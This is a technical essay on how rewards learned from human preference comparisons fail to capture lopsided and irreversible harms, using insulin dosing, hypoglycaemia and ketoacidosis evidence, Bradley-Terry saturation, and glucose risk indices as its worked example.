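# Encoding asymmetric and irreversible harms in rewards learned from human feedback

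## Insulin dosing as an example of lopsided and lasting harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a machine when nobody can write down exactly what it should aim for. People judge examples of behaviour, a program fits a scoring function to their judgements, and a second program searches for behaviour that scores well. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method emerged for problems where designing the scoring function by hand is hard. Developers now use it mainly to train language models.

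The method is harder to apply when some mistakes do far more harm than others of the same size, and when some of the harm lasts. Insulin dosing has both features. It is also unusually well measured, because clinicians have studied the effects of doses that are too high or too low for decades. Many people with diabetes already let an algorithm handle part of their dosing.

### Insulin and the glucose thresholds

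Body cells need the hormone insulin to take up the sugar glucose from the blood. In type 1 diabetes, an autoimmune disease, the body stops producing insulin, and people have to take it every day for life. Too little insulin leaves glucose in the blood, while too much lowers glucose below what the brain needs. A healthy pancreas releases less insulin as glucose falls, but nobody can switch off a dose already under the skin. The German Center for Diabetes Research's *Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) describes hybrid closed-loop systems, which partly automate treatment. An algorithm adjusts the flow from an insulin pump using readings from a sensor under the skin, but the user still works out and delivers the dose for each meal.

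Clinicians divide blood glucose into bands, measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee, 2024) gives the goals below for most adults who wear a glucose sensor.

| Blood glucose | Name | Goal, as a share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 54 mg/dL | Level 2 hypoglycaemia | Under 1% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | Hypoglycaemia | Under 4% |
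| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Target range | Over 70% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Hyperglycaemia | Under 25% |
| Above 250 mg/dL | Level 2 hyperglycaemia | Under 5% |

These goals already reflect a lopsided judgement. They allow about six hours a day above the range but less than one hour below it. For older adults, the committee widens the gap to twelve hours above and fifteen minutes below.

An episode counts as severe hypoglycaemia when the person needs someone else's help to recover, whatever the glucose reading. But *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* (Williams, Rand and colleagues, 2026) labels all time below 54 mg/dL as severe, so anyone who pools data from several studies has to check which meaning each one uses.

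### What low glucose does

The body responds to falling glucose in stages. According to *The challenge of assessing impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia in diabetes*, hormonal defences start at about 70 mg/dL, warning symptoms at about 60, and symptoms caused by the brain running short of glucose at about 50. People differ a good deal. *Brain glucose metabolism during hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes* describes some whose thinking suffers between 54 and 72 mg/dL and others who function well below 45.

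A person who notices low blood sugar in time eats about 15 grams of carbohydrate and checks again 15 minutes later. Without treatment, the episode can progress to unconsciousness, seizure, coma or death. Severe episodes remain common even among people with glucose sensors. Canha, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Time below range alone is insufficient to identify severe hypoglycaemia risk*, followed 848 French adults with type 1 diabetes who used sensors, and 11.7% reported at least one severe episode within a year. Another 1,079 participants never completed the follow-up questionnaire, so the true rate could be different. In Edinburgh, Zammitt, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia and severe hypoglycaemia in adults*, surveyed 782 adults, and 5.3% reported a recent severe episode.

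Deaths from hypoglycaemia are harder to count because the cause can rarely be proven in a single case. Berry, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of technology on impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia*, estimate that it accounts for 8% of deaths among people with type 1 diabetes under 55. *Brain glucose metabolism* gives a range of 4 to 10% and attributes most of these deaths to accidents or heart trouble during a low. *Recommendations for recognizing, risk stratifying, treating, and managing children and adolescents* advises doctors to certify hypoglycaemia as one of several concurrent causes.

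The worst survivable outcome is brain injury. Barbara, Mégarbane and colleagues (2017), in *Functional outcome of patients with prolonged hypoglycemic encephalopathy*, traced 49 intensive-care patients who were still in a coma a day after admission although their glucose was back to normal. At least a year later, 31 of them had died or could not walk unaided. That group included all 15 patients whose glucose had stayed low for eight hours or more, and 5 of the 12 whose glucose had stayed low for less than five hours. The researchers knew the duration for only 27 patients. Also, 13 of the 20 deaths in intensive care were related to a decision to limit treatment, so the results partly reflect the doctors' expectations.

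Repeated lows also make later ones harder to notice. Each one blunts the adrenaline response to the next, until thinking fails before glucose has dropped far enough to cause sweating and shaking. Clinicians call this impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia, and 21% of the Edinburgh adults had it. Berry and colleagues put the resulting increase in severe episodes at sixfold.

Some of the loss is recoverable. In experiments from the 1990s that Berry and colleagues review, people who strictly avoided lows for three weeks to three months regained warning symptoms. Adrenaline responses recovered in some of these studies but stayed impaired in another. In the study that measured glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, the glucagon response improved by only about 20%, and people who had lived with diabetes for more than 15 years recovered very little. Some of the regimens required daily clinic visits,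 which ordinary care could not provide.

### What high glucose does

High glucose does its damage over years, mostly to the small blood vessels and nerves. The main evidence is the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which randomised people with type 1 diabetes to intensive or standard treatment. Glucose averaged roughly 154 mg/dL with intensive treatment and 212 with standard treatment. Intensive treatment cut the onset and progression of eye, kidney and nerve disease by 50 to 76%. After the trial the two groups' glucose levels converged, but the difference in complications persisted for two decades, an effect clinicians call metabolic memory. A reading of 120 mg/dL today therefore doesn't show how much damage a person has already accumulated.

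High glucose can also become dangerous quickly. Without enough insulin, the body burns fat instead of glucose, and acidic ketones build up in the blood. This condition, diabetic ketoacidosis, develops over hours to days. The ADA committee reports that about 0.2% of people with type 1 diabetes admitted for it die in hospital, but that people discharged after an episode die over the next year at 13 times the general population's rate. *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* describes the same pattern in Norway, where few patients died in hospital but many died in the following five years. About one in ten patients with ketoacidosis arrives with glucose below 200 mg/dL, so a harm score based on glucose alone would rate some of these emergencies as mild.

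Ketoacidosis may even kill more people than hypoglycaemia does. *Excess Mortality in an Inception Cohort of Childhood Diabetes Diagnosed 1990–2010* (Lain, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) linked 5,417 Australian children with diabetes to death records. Acute complications accounted for 26% of the deaths. Of these, 59% had a record of ketoacidosis and 23% of hypoglycaemia, while a further 15% had a code for coma that does not distinguish high from low blood sugar. The study probably undercounts hypoglycaemia, which leaves little trace after death, but it is still good evidence that hyperglycaemia is not a purely slow harm.

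Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, in *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, compared 7,088 young people on closed-loop systems, which automate insulin dosing, with 6,834 who adjusted their pumps by hand. Closed-loop users had better average glucose and fewer hypoglycaemic comas (0.62 against 0.91 per 100 patient-years), but more ketoacidosis (1.74 against 0.96). The overall rate of severe hypoglycaemia did not differ significantly. If the systems caused these differences, they caused between two and three extra cases of ketoacidosis for each coma avoided. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many cases of ketoacidosis an objective treats as equal to one coma.

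The causal reading is open to doubt because these patients were not randomised. In the trials pooled in *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, seven of the eight ketoacidosis cases occurred in the automated arm, which supports the causal reading only weakly because there were so few cases. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* finds no consistent excess across trials and attributes the cases to failed infusion sets or misuse of the device, not to the algorithm. The distinction between device problems and algorithm errors matters less than it seems when choosing an objective, because a dosing system has to cope with problems such as a blocked tube.

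### One dose in the terms of reinforcement learning

Suppose that at six in the evening a person's glucose is 190 mg/dL and rising, two units of insulin from an earlier dose are still active, and dinner is on the table. That description is the *state*: everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. The *action* is the dose, say five units. A *policy* is the rule that picks a dose in this state and in every other. After each step, perhaps every five minutes, the learner receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when things go better. The *return* adds up the rewards from now on and shrinks the later ones by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

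G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The learner looks for the policy with the highest average return. The standard theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

A badly chosen state can hide a harm before anyone collects human judgements. Canha and colleagues found that spending more than 6% of the time below 70 mg/dL clearly raised the risk of a severe episode only in people with impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia. People with impaired awareness who spent that much time low had 3.3 times the odds of a severe episode compared with people who had normal awareness and spent almost no time low. If the state includes glucose readings but not awareness, patients with very different risks can look identical.

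The discount factor can do the same. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a low four hours after the dose keeps 62% of its weight, and a low after a full day keeps about 6%. The weight on eye disease ten years away is too small to store as a standard floating-point number. Giving it half weight would require a γ of about 0.9999993. So an objective can appear to rank quick harms far above slow ones only because its designer picked a conventional value of γ.

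### Learning the reward from comparisons

Learning from human feedback replaces the hand-written reward with a fitted one, in three steps.

A rater, perhaps a diabetes nurse, compares two records of glucose and doses, A and B, and picks the better one. Many raters do this for many pairs.

*Fit.* A reward model r gives each record a score, usually the sum of the rewards it assigns to the separate steps. The Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, links scores to choices:

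P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

L = − Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

over all the pairs. If the model puts the preferred record three points ahead, that pair adds 0.05 to the loss. If it puts the record three points behind, the pair adds 3.05, and the next update pushes the two scores hard in the other direction. Once the model ranks a pair correctly and by a wide margin, that pair has almost no further influence.

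A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for a policy that earns a high return under the learned reward r, so any error in r becomes an error in what the policy is optimised for. Lambert points out that raters' preferences drift as they label, and that a reward model reduces many considerations to one number.

Diabetes researchers usually run the search in a metabolic simulator, where a policy can overdose virtual patients thousands of times without harming anyone. The simulator is a set of differential equations that tracks how a meal enters the blood, how the body absorbs injected insulin and how glucose responds, with different settings for each virtual patient. The best known comes from the universities of Virginia and Padua. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-dosing algorithms. The standard output is a glucose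 curve, which doesn't show harms such as seizures or failing eyesight. Researchers therefore have to calculate the harm from the curve, commonly with a risk index, a formula that turns glucose readings into a severity score.

### Three things "asymmetric" can mean

Sometimes "asymmetric" means that the body suffers more damage per mg/dL when blood glucose falls than when it rises. From 110 mg/dL, a fall of 60 leads to 50, where confusion sets in, while a rise of 60 leads to 170, which is inside the target range.

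An insulin dosing error in one direction may do more harm than an equal error in the other. Suppose one unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the right dose would bring them to 110. One unit too many leaves them at 60, and one too few leaves them at 160. The two errors also differ in how easily they can be corrected. A later dose can make up for too little insulin, but the only remedy for too much is sugar or an injection of glucagon, and someone has to notice the low first. With bigger errors, too little insulin can be more harmful. A pump that delivers nothing all night may put its user in hospital with ketoacidosis, while the same number of extra units spread over a day of meals might have done little harm. Asymmetric harm in the strict sense means that an error in one direction does much more harm than an equal error in the other, and it has to be judged state by state.

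There is also a moral difference between harm that treatment causes and benefit that it withholds. Insulin causes most of these lows, while the highs come from insufficiently treated disease. The ADA committee recommends looser goals where the harms of treatment exceed its benefits, and it cites the ACCORD trial in type 2 diabetes, which stopped early because more people died under intensive treatment. That reasoning counts a death the same whether treatment or undertreatment caused it. A rater who considers a death from an overdose worse than a death from neglect is adding a moral judgment that glucose data don't contain. There are respectable grounds for that judgment, but a choice between A and B does not by itself show whether the rater was thinking of physiology or blame.

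### Severe harm and lasting harm

Severity is how bad a harm is while it lasts, and is separate from permanence. A harm is irreversible if it permanently removes outcomes that were attainable before it, and partly irreversible if the person can regain some of them, slowly or with difficulty.

A hypoglycaemic seizure in a healthy young person is severe but usually does no lasting harm. Most people with type 1 diabetes recover uneventfully even from lows that cause seizures or coma, and children's thinking generally returns to normal within an hour of treatment, or within 36 hours after a severe event. *Clinical Aspects and Molecular Mechanisms of Cognitive Dysfunction in Children and Adolescents* reports that in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, the intensively treated group had more lows but did no worse on tests of intelligence and memory after 18 years. However, longer follow-up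 of the same trial links repeated severe episodes to a greater decline in mental speed and efficiency, and in older people severe lows are associated with dementia.

Impaired awareness of low blood sugar in someone who has had diabetes for twenty years is the opposite case. It does not hurt, and on an ordinary day both the person and the glucose curve look normal. But the person has lost the ability to notice the next low in time, and will probably recover little of it.

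The patients Barbara and colleagues followed suffered severe harm, and for most of them it was lasting. Five could not walk unaided when they left intensive care but could a year later.

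## Why comparisons reveal which outcome is worse but not how much worse

A nurse compares two pairs of overnight glucose records. In the first pair, one person sleeps at 120 mg/dL and the other at 190. In the second pair, one person sleeps at 120 and the other has a seizure and falls into a coma. The nurse picks the 120 record both times, and the dataset stores the two choices in the same way, with nothing to show that the second mattered far more.

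Disagreement among raters gives some information about how much worse an outcome is, because a Bradley-Terry model puts two scores closer together the more evenly the raters split. This works for moderate gaps but fails for extreme harms, because raters no longer disagree about which outcome is worse.

### Where the logistic curve flattens

Beyond a score gap of about five, the logistic curve is nearly flat. Suppose each rater independently dissents with probability q. The chance of no dissent in n answers is (1 − q)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of at least one dissent takes n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) comparisons.

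| Score gap | Raters who agree | One dissent in every | Comparisons for a 95% chance of one dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 21 | 62 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 149 | about 450 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | about 66,000 |

For a reward gap of 1,000, the number of comparisons needed to expect one dissent has 435 digits. Even a single dissent would give only a very rough estimate of the gap. In any dataset that people could collect, the labels would be unanimous for a gap of 1,000, and usually for a gap of 10 too.

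*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to the slope of the curve. The error in the score is roughly the error in the estimated agreement rate divided by that slope. The slope is 0.25 where the two scores are equal and about 0.000045 where they differ by 10, so the same small error in the agreement rate produces a score error roughly 5,500 times as large at that gap. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

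These figures assume that raters never make mistakes. But *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites human error rates of 12 to 37% in an earlier preference-learning study. Those rates come from ordinary comparisons, and people surely do better when one of the records ends in a coma. Even a very low error rate distorts the estimate, though. If one rater in a hundred clicks the wrong button, the best-fitting gap is ln 99, or about 4.6, regardless of how many raters take part or how bad the coma is.

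*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes that 10% of answers are random, because human error does not vanish as the reward gap becomes extreme. The correction is sensible, but it makes large gaps even harder to tell apart. Half of the random answers are wrong, so predicted agreement can never exceed 95%. Predicted agreement is now 94.4% for a gap of 5 and rounds to 95.0% for gaps of both 10 and 1,000. Telling 5 from 10 at two standard errors takes more than 5,000 comparisons, and telling 10 from 1,000 takes more than 100 million.

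### The penalty sets the fitted size

Suppose n raters all choose the quiet night over the coma. Each answer adds log(1 + e⁻ᵍ) to the loss, where g is the fitted gap. This term keeps shrinking as g grows, so the best fit is an infinite gap. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for finite scores, which Ford proved in 1957. For every way of splitting the outcomes into two groups, each group must contain an outcome that beats one in the other group at least once. This condition fails if any outcome loses every comparison.

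The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large scores. Take a penalty of half the squared gap. The fit then minimises

n · log(1 + e⁻ᵍ) + g²/2

and the minimum lies where the pull of the answers equals the pull of the penalty:

n / (1 + eᵍ) = g

The fitted gap that solves the equation is about 3.4 with 100 unanimous comparisons, 5.2 with 1,000, 7.2 with 10,000 and 11.4 with a million. The equation doesn't include the true harm, which could affect the fitted gap only by causing a rater to dissent. If the true gap is 10, a thousand raters will still all agree about 96% of the time. So with 1,000 comparisons, true gaps of 10 and 1,000 will nearly always lead to the same fitted gap of 5.2.

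Weakening the penalty, by contrast, changes the fitted gap considerably. With 100 comparisons, a penalty one hundredth as strong raises the gap from 3.4 to 7.2. Neural reward models apply their penalties to thousands or billions of weights, which makes the effect harder to calculate, but the designer still has to choose a strength. Christiano and colleagues tuned theirs to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. That is a reasonable way to tune a model to predict choices, but it is unrelated to how bad the worst outcome is.

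### How a wrong size changes the policy

Suppose a more aggressive insulin dose adds one point of reward by improving ordinary glucose control but causes a coma with probability p. If a coma lowers the reward by g points, the dose raises the expected reward whenever p × g is below 1. With the fitted gap of 5.2, that holds for any risk up to about 19%. If a coma should lower the reward by 1,000 points, the risk must stay below 0.1%, and a policy that runs a 19% risk loses about 190 points on average for every point it gains.

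The usual check on a reward model would not reveal the error, because it measures how often the model picks the same record as the raters, and this model ranks the coma last every time. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) argue that a system choosing under uncertainty needs the strength of preferences as well as their direction. They use a similar case, in which a risky action that is "usually good, occasionally catastrophic" is compared with a safe but mediocre one. When the outcome of every action is certain, order is enough, since the best action is the one with the best outcome. But the outcome of an insulin dose is uncertain, because nobody knows exactly how much the person will eat, how fast the insulin will act or whether they will go for a run.

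One response is to use only the order of the rewards and ignore their magnitudes. *GOPO* (2026) describes a training method for language models that does this, updating the policy from the ranks of its outputs. This avoids false precision, but it cannot protect against rare catastrophes, because the worst outcome in a group gets the lowest rank whether it is a coma or a slightly high reading among otherwise perfect nights.

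### What choices can and cannot identify

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what different kinds of feedback identify and shows, counterintuitively, that raters who make mistakes can reveal more than raters who never do.

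Error-free raters reveal which record has the higher return. In some environments, their comparisons fit any reward that ranks the steps the same way and keeps zero at zero, so a harm of 10 and a harm of 1,000 fit equally well. In other environments, comparisons reveal more because each return sums many steps, and a choice between one bad hour and several milder ones gives some information about the ratio of their harms. Raters with exactly logistic noise reveal differences in return, since their error rate depends on the gap, but recovering those differences requires unlimited data and the exact form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result fails for many other kinds of error. Choices between lotteries, in which the rater compares probabilities of outcomes, identify the reward up to its scale and a few changes that don't affect which policy is best.

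So comparisons identify the order of outcomes under fairly mild assumptions, but they identify how far apart the outcomes are only if the noise model is right. That is especially hard to achieve for extreme harms, because the estimated differences depend on the far tail of the model's curve, where there are almost no answers to check its shape against.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that if raters judge each record by the rewards in it, even unlimited error-free comparisons may fail to determine the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a cautious dose always leads to an acceptable night, while a bold dose leads to an excellent night nine times in ten and a coma otherwise. Compared with the acceptable night, the coma could be twice as bad as the excellent night is good, or a thousand times as bad.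 Raters would order the three nights the same way in either case, although the bold dose is the better choice in the first case and far worse than the cautious dose in the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people may judge the quality of decisions instead, so that a reckless dose counts as bad even if it turned out well. They prove that such comparisons identify a reward with the correct optimal policies, but this assumes that raters can recognise the best decision. A nurse looking at a glucose curve would have to know the odds of a coma for each dose and already have the trade-off in mind.

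### The 2025 case for asking how much

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) formalise this problem as an impossibility theorem for language models in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In their example, two models answer three prompts. Model A fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B writes slightly better answers to the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Counting wins favours model B by two to one.

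Suppose one model answers one prompt better and a second model answers another prompt better. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that each wants a different model. Their comparison data would be identical, so any algorithm that uses only those data must pick the same model for both developers, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

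How often raters disagree doesn't reliably show how much worse one outcome is, a problem the theorem doesn't cover because it treats each label as a fixed verdict. Whitfill and Slocum point out that almost everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the rates of agreement match even though the stakes differ. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair. This second point is weaker, because a reward model can pool similar pairs, but pooling doesn't help with the spelling example, where raters agree in both cases.

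Their alternative is to ask raters how much of a fixed budget they would pay to swap the worse answer for the better one. Five raters together made more than 25,000 of these judgements, which reportedly took 6 to 10% longer than plain choices. The researchers then compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a version of DPO that fits the stated amounts.

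In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which whole model they preferred. The method that used stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where they scored 92% and 33% respectively. In a larger test with real ratings, both methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each case by the stated amount widened the difference to 56.7% against 52.8%, but DPO did better on matters of style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. We would expect this pattern if using amounts shifted effort towards the pairs that matter.

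This is good evidence that strength of preference contains usable information, though some of the supporting arguments are less convincing. Whitfill and Slocum object to the Bradley-Terry model because the stated amounts do not follow a logistic distribution, but the model only requires logistic noise around the gap for each pair and does not restrict how gaps are distributed across pairs. The payments were also hypothetical, and the stakes were modest. Their example of a high amount, for replacing a useless answer about data structures, is about 50 times their example of a low one, for a slightly more informative definition of "nuclear family". This does not show whether people can state sensible amounts when comparing a coma with a mildly high night, and a fixed budget limits how large those amounts can be.

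Other researchers infer the strength of a preference from data that raters already produce. Kaufmann and colleagues use response time, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, and compare times only within groups such as one rater's answers. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, their method matched a Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83% of the data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits a model to graded labels such as "much better". Both signals can fail to distinguish among the strongest preferences, because response times can't fall below zero and raters can choose "much better" whether the worse outcome is a bad night or a death.

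### The 2026 analysis of what the fit recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data and ask what a Bradley-Terry fit does with them, whether or not the model is true. The model can represent a set of choice probabilities exactly when those probabilities could have come from two independent sources, one supplying winners and one supplying losers. If the data really arise that way, the score of an outcome y is

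r(y) = log( p₊(y) / p₋(y) )

where p₊ is how often y appears among the winners and p₋ how often among the losers. This makes it plain what the score measures. A coma that appears only among the losers has a score of minus infinity, and so does any trivial blemish that never wins.

When the condition fails, the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the model was true and 6.6 when it was false, although the scores had converged to the same target in both cases. More data would not remove the 6.6-point error. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong when someone creates one response by editing the other. A designer who produces a harmful glucose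 record by raising a single dose in a safe one does something very similar.

They also find that large gaps make learning easier. This is consistent with the argument above because they measure accuracy by whether the model orders outcomes correctly. In one experiment they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ranks, which removes all information about the sizes of the gaps, and the fitted models ordered the outcomes *better*, especially with little data. A reward model can therefore score very well on the standard measure even when the sizes of its gaps are meaningless. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure that would detect this, the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps. Computing it exactly requires the true sizes, which nobody has for real harms.

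### Can a chain of smaller steps measure a large gap?

A good reply to the argument from saturation is that raters can compare each outcome with one slightly worse, instead of comparing a quiet night with a coma directly. The fitted gaps then add up to the gap between the two.

Suppose ten links of one point each connect the two ends. About 73% of raters agree on the order within each link, so each link is easy to measure. With 100 comparisons per link, or 1,000 in all, the estimate of the total gap of 10 has a standard error of about 0.7. Comparing the two ends directly takes about 66,000 comparisons for a good chance of even one dissent. At 100 comparisons per link, a gap of 1,000 would need only 100,000 comparisons. The hard part would be finding a thousand intermediate outcomes, each so close to the next that more than a quarter of raters disagree with the majority about the order.

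Chen and colleagues apply a related idea to training. Their algorithm compares the current policy with a reference policy and periodically replaces the reference with a better one to keep the two from drifting too far apart. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially. Ignoring constants, this is an improvement only for ranges above about 21. But the algorithm searches for good responses and doesn't need to measure how bad the worst ones are. Each response in their setting also has a fixed reward, so there are no gambles to evaluate.

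A chain of comparisons fails if any two neighboring outcomes are too far apart in severity. Designers can order episodes of low blood sugar from an hour at 65 mg/dL to an episode that needs another person's help, and perhaps on to a seizure with full recovery. The next step might be lasting brain injury, and nearly every rater will prefer the seizure with full recovery. That comparison is then saturated, so the penalty again determines the size of the gap. Designers can add steps in between, such as mild but permanent memory loss, but these help only if raters understand them and sometimes disagree about their order.

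Errors in such links also affect every total that includes them. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers three options where 99% of people prefer the first to the third and 2% prefer the third to the second. If a model learns the 99% as 98.01%, the score gap between the first and third is 3.9, and the model predicts an even split between the first and second. If it learns 99.99%, the gap is 9.2, and it predicts that more than 95% will choose the first over the second.

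Two kinds of outcome can also have no chain of comparisons linking them. If raters compare episodes of hypoglycaemia only with each other, and do the same for hyperglycaemia, adding any constant to all the scores in one group leaves every prediction unchanged. The data then can't show how bad hypoglycaemia is relative to hyperglycaemia, however many of these comparisons there are.

The most basic objection is that the unit of reward measures how often raters agree. A one-point gap means 73% agreement, whatever the reason for the disagreement. Raters may split over two kinds of brain injury because they have never seen either, and agree about 65 against 75 mg/dL because the difference is obvious on the screen. Adding up these gaps mixes how bad the outcomes are with how easy they are to judge, and more data cannot separate the two.

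### Severe events are rarely in the data

The discussion so far has assumed that raters see the coma, but in most datasets they would not. Karges and colleagues found a rate among young closed-loop users equivalent to about one hypoglycaemic coma per 59,000 days of glucose records. At that rate, a dataset of 10,000 random pairs of days would have about a 71% chance of containing no coma.

Collecting comparisons during training may not help. Christiano and colleagues drew their pairs from the agent's own behaviour, so an event becomes scarcer in the data as the policy learns to avoid it. They also favoured pairs on which several reward models disagreed about the winner. The models might all rank a coma last while their estimates of how bad it is differ a hundredfold, and this rule would not favour pairs that include it. The weighting that Pukdee and colleagues describe makes this worse, because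 a large error on a very rare pair barely changes the loss.

A designer can simulate as many comas as they want, and including some is worthwhile because a reward model trained without any may rank them incorrectly. But a thousand extra comparisons between a coma and a quiet night would produce a thousand identical answers and a fitted reward gap of about 5.2.

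## Building a severity scale from clinical judgement

If more comparisons cannot show how bad a coma is, its severity has to come from another source. Diabetes researchers have quantified severity with risk indices since the 1990s. Any index that covers both low and high blood glucose sets how many hours at 250 mg/dL count the same as one hour at 54 mg/dL. That number differs by more than a factor of three between well-known indices, mostly for reasons that have little to do with medicine.

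### Kovatchev's symmetric scale

A glucose meter reads from about 20 to 600 mg/dL. Hypoglycaemia takes up 50 of those units and hyperglycaemia 420, so a few low readings almost vanish when anyone averages them with the highs. Kovatchev, Straume and colleagues (2000), in *Risk Analysis of Blood Glucose Data*, corrected this by stretching the low end of the scale until it was as long as the high end. They looked for a function of the form

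f(BG) = γ[(ln BG)^α − β]

where BG is blood glucose, and imposed two symmetries. The ends of the scale must mirror each other, f(600) = −f(20), and so must the edges of the target range, f(180) = −f(70). Each condition places β halfway between two transformed readings. Setting the two midpoints equal leaves one equation for α:

(ln 600)^α + (ln 20)^α = (ln 180)^α + (ln 70)^α

A plain logarithm, with α = 1, almost solves it, because 20 × 600 is 12,000 and 70 × 180 is 12,600. The positive solution is about 1.084, which makes β 5.381. The last constant, γ = 1.509, puts the ends of the scale at plus and minus √10, so that squaring and multiplying by ten gives a risk between 0 and 100:

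f(BG) = 1.509[(ln BG)^1.084 − 5.381]

r(BG) = 10 f(BG)²

These constants work only for readings in mg/dL. For mmol/L, the unit most countries use, the same conditions give 1.794, 1.026 and 1.861.

The risk score is zero at about 112 mg/dL. A fall of 58 mg/dL from there, to 54, scores 18.5, while an equal rise, to 170, scores only 6.0. The function therefore weights a fall more heavily than an equal rise, but it treats the clinical bands symmetrically because it was built to score 70 the same as 180 and 20 the same as 600.

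To score a whole record, Kovatchev and colleagues calculate separate scores for low and high readings. The Low Blood Glucose Index is the sum of r over the readings where f is negative, divided by the total number of readings. The High Blood Glucose Index does the same where f is positive. A day of hourly readings with one at 54 and the rest at 112 has a low index of 18.5/24, or about 0.8.

### The test on 96 adults

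Kovatchev and colleagues tested the indices on 96 adults with type 1 diabetes, 43 of whom had at least two severe episodes of hypoglycaemia in the previous year and 53 of whom had none. Participants measured their glucose at home for a month, about 135 times on average, and then kept a diary of severe episodes for six months.

Average glucose, glucose variability and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly two months, did not separate the two groups. The low index did separate them, averaging 5.2 for people with a history of severe episodes and 2.0 for the others. A model that combined it with two measures of how fast the risk rose and fell classified 77% of the participants correctly, compared with 55% for guessing "no history" every time. With the person's history added, the same measures explained 46% of the variance in severe episodes over the following six months.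 Researchers on the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial had explained about 7% with the variables known to them.

The low index accounts for only part of this result, since an earlier analysis using just the index and the person's history had already reached 40%. The team also sought out people with recurrent severe episodes, which makes the groups easier to tell apart than they would be in an ordinary clinic. Still, the result is outcome evidence, which few severity scales have.

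The evidence for the high index is weaker. Its correlation with HbA1c was 0.7, no better than that of average glucose, and it correlated with average glucose at 0.98.

None of these results tests the exchange rate between low and high scores. If every high score were multiplied by five, the low index would predict severe episodes just as well, and the high index would keep its correlation of 0.7. Kovatchev and colleagues describe the two indices as "comparable and additive", but the indices are additive only because the researchers chose to give readings of 70 and 180 equal scores. The team did this to stop standard statistical methods from overlooking low readings.

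### Magni's version for insulin pumps

Magni, Raimondo and colleagues (2007), in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, kept the form of Kovatchev's function but changed the constants "to better suit control performance results". They were testing an algorithm for insulin pumps on 100 virtual patients. They set r(70) = r(280) = 25 and r(50) = r(400), so a reading of 70 is as bad as 280, whereas Kovatchev's function had equated it with 180.

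The 2007 paper states the conditions without printing the constants. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) gives a set that satisfies them:

r(BG) = 10(3.5506[(ln BG)^0.8353 − 3.7932])²

This function equals 25.0 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, and 56.3 at both 50 and 400. It reaches zero at about 139 mg/dL, higher than Kovatchev's does, so a controller that minimises it will aim for a higher glucose level. That leaves more room for error above the dangerously low range.

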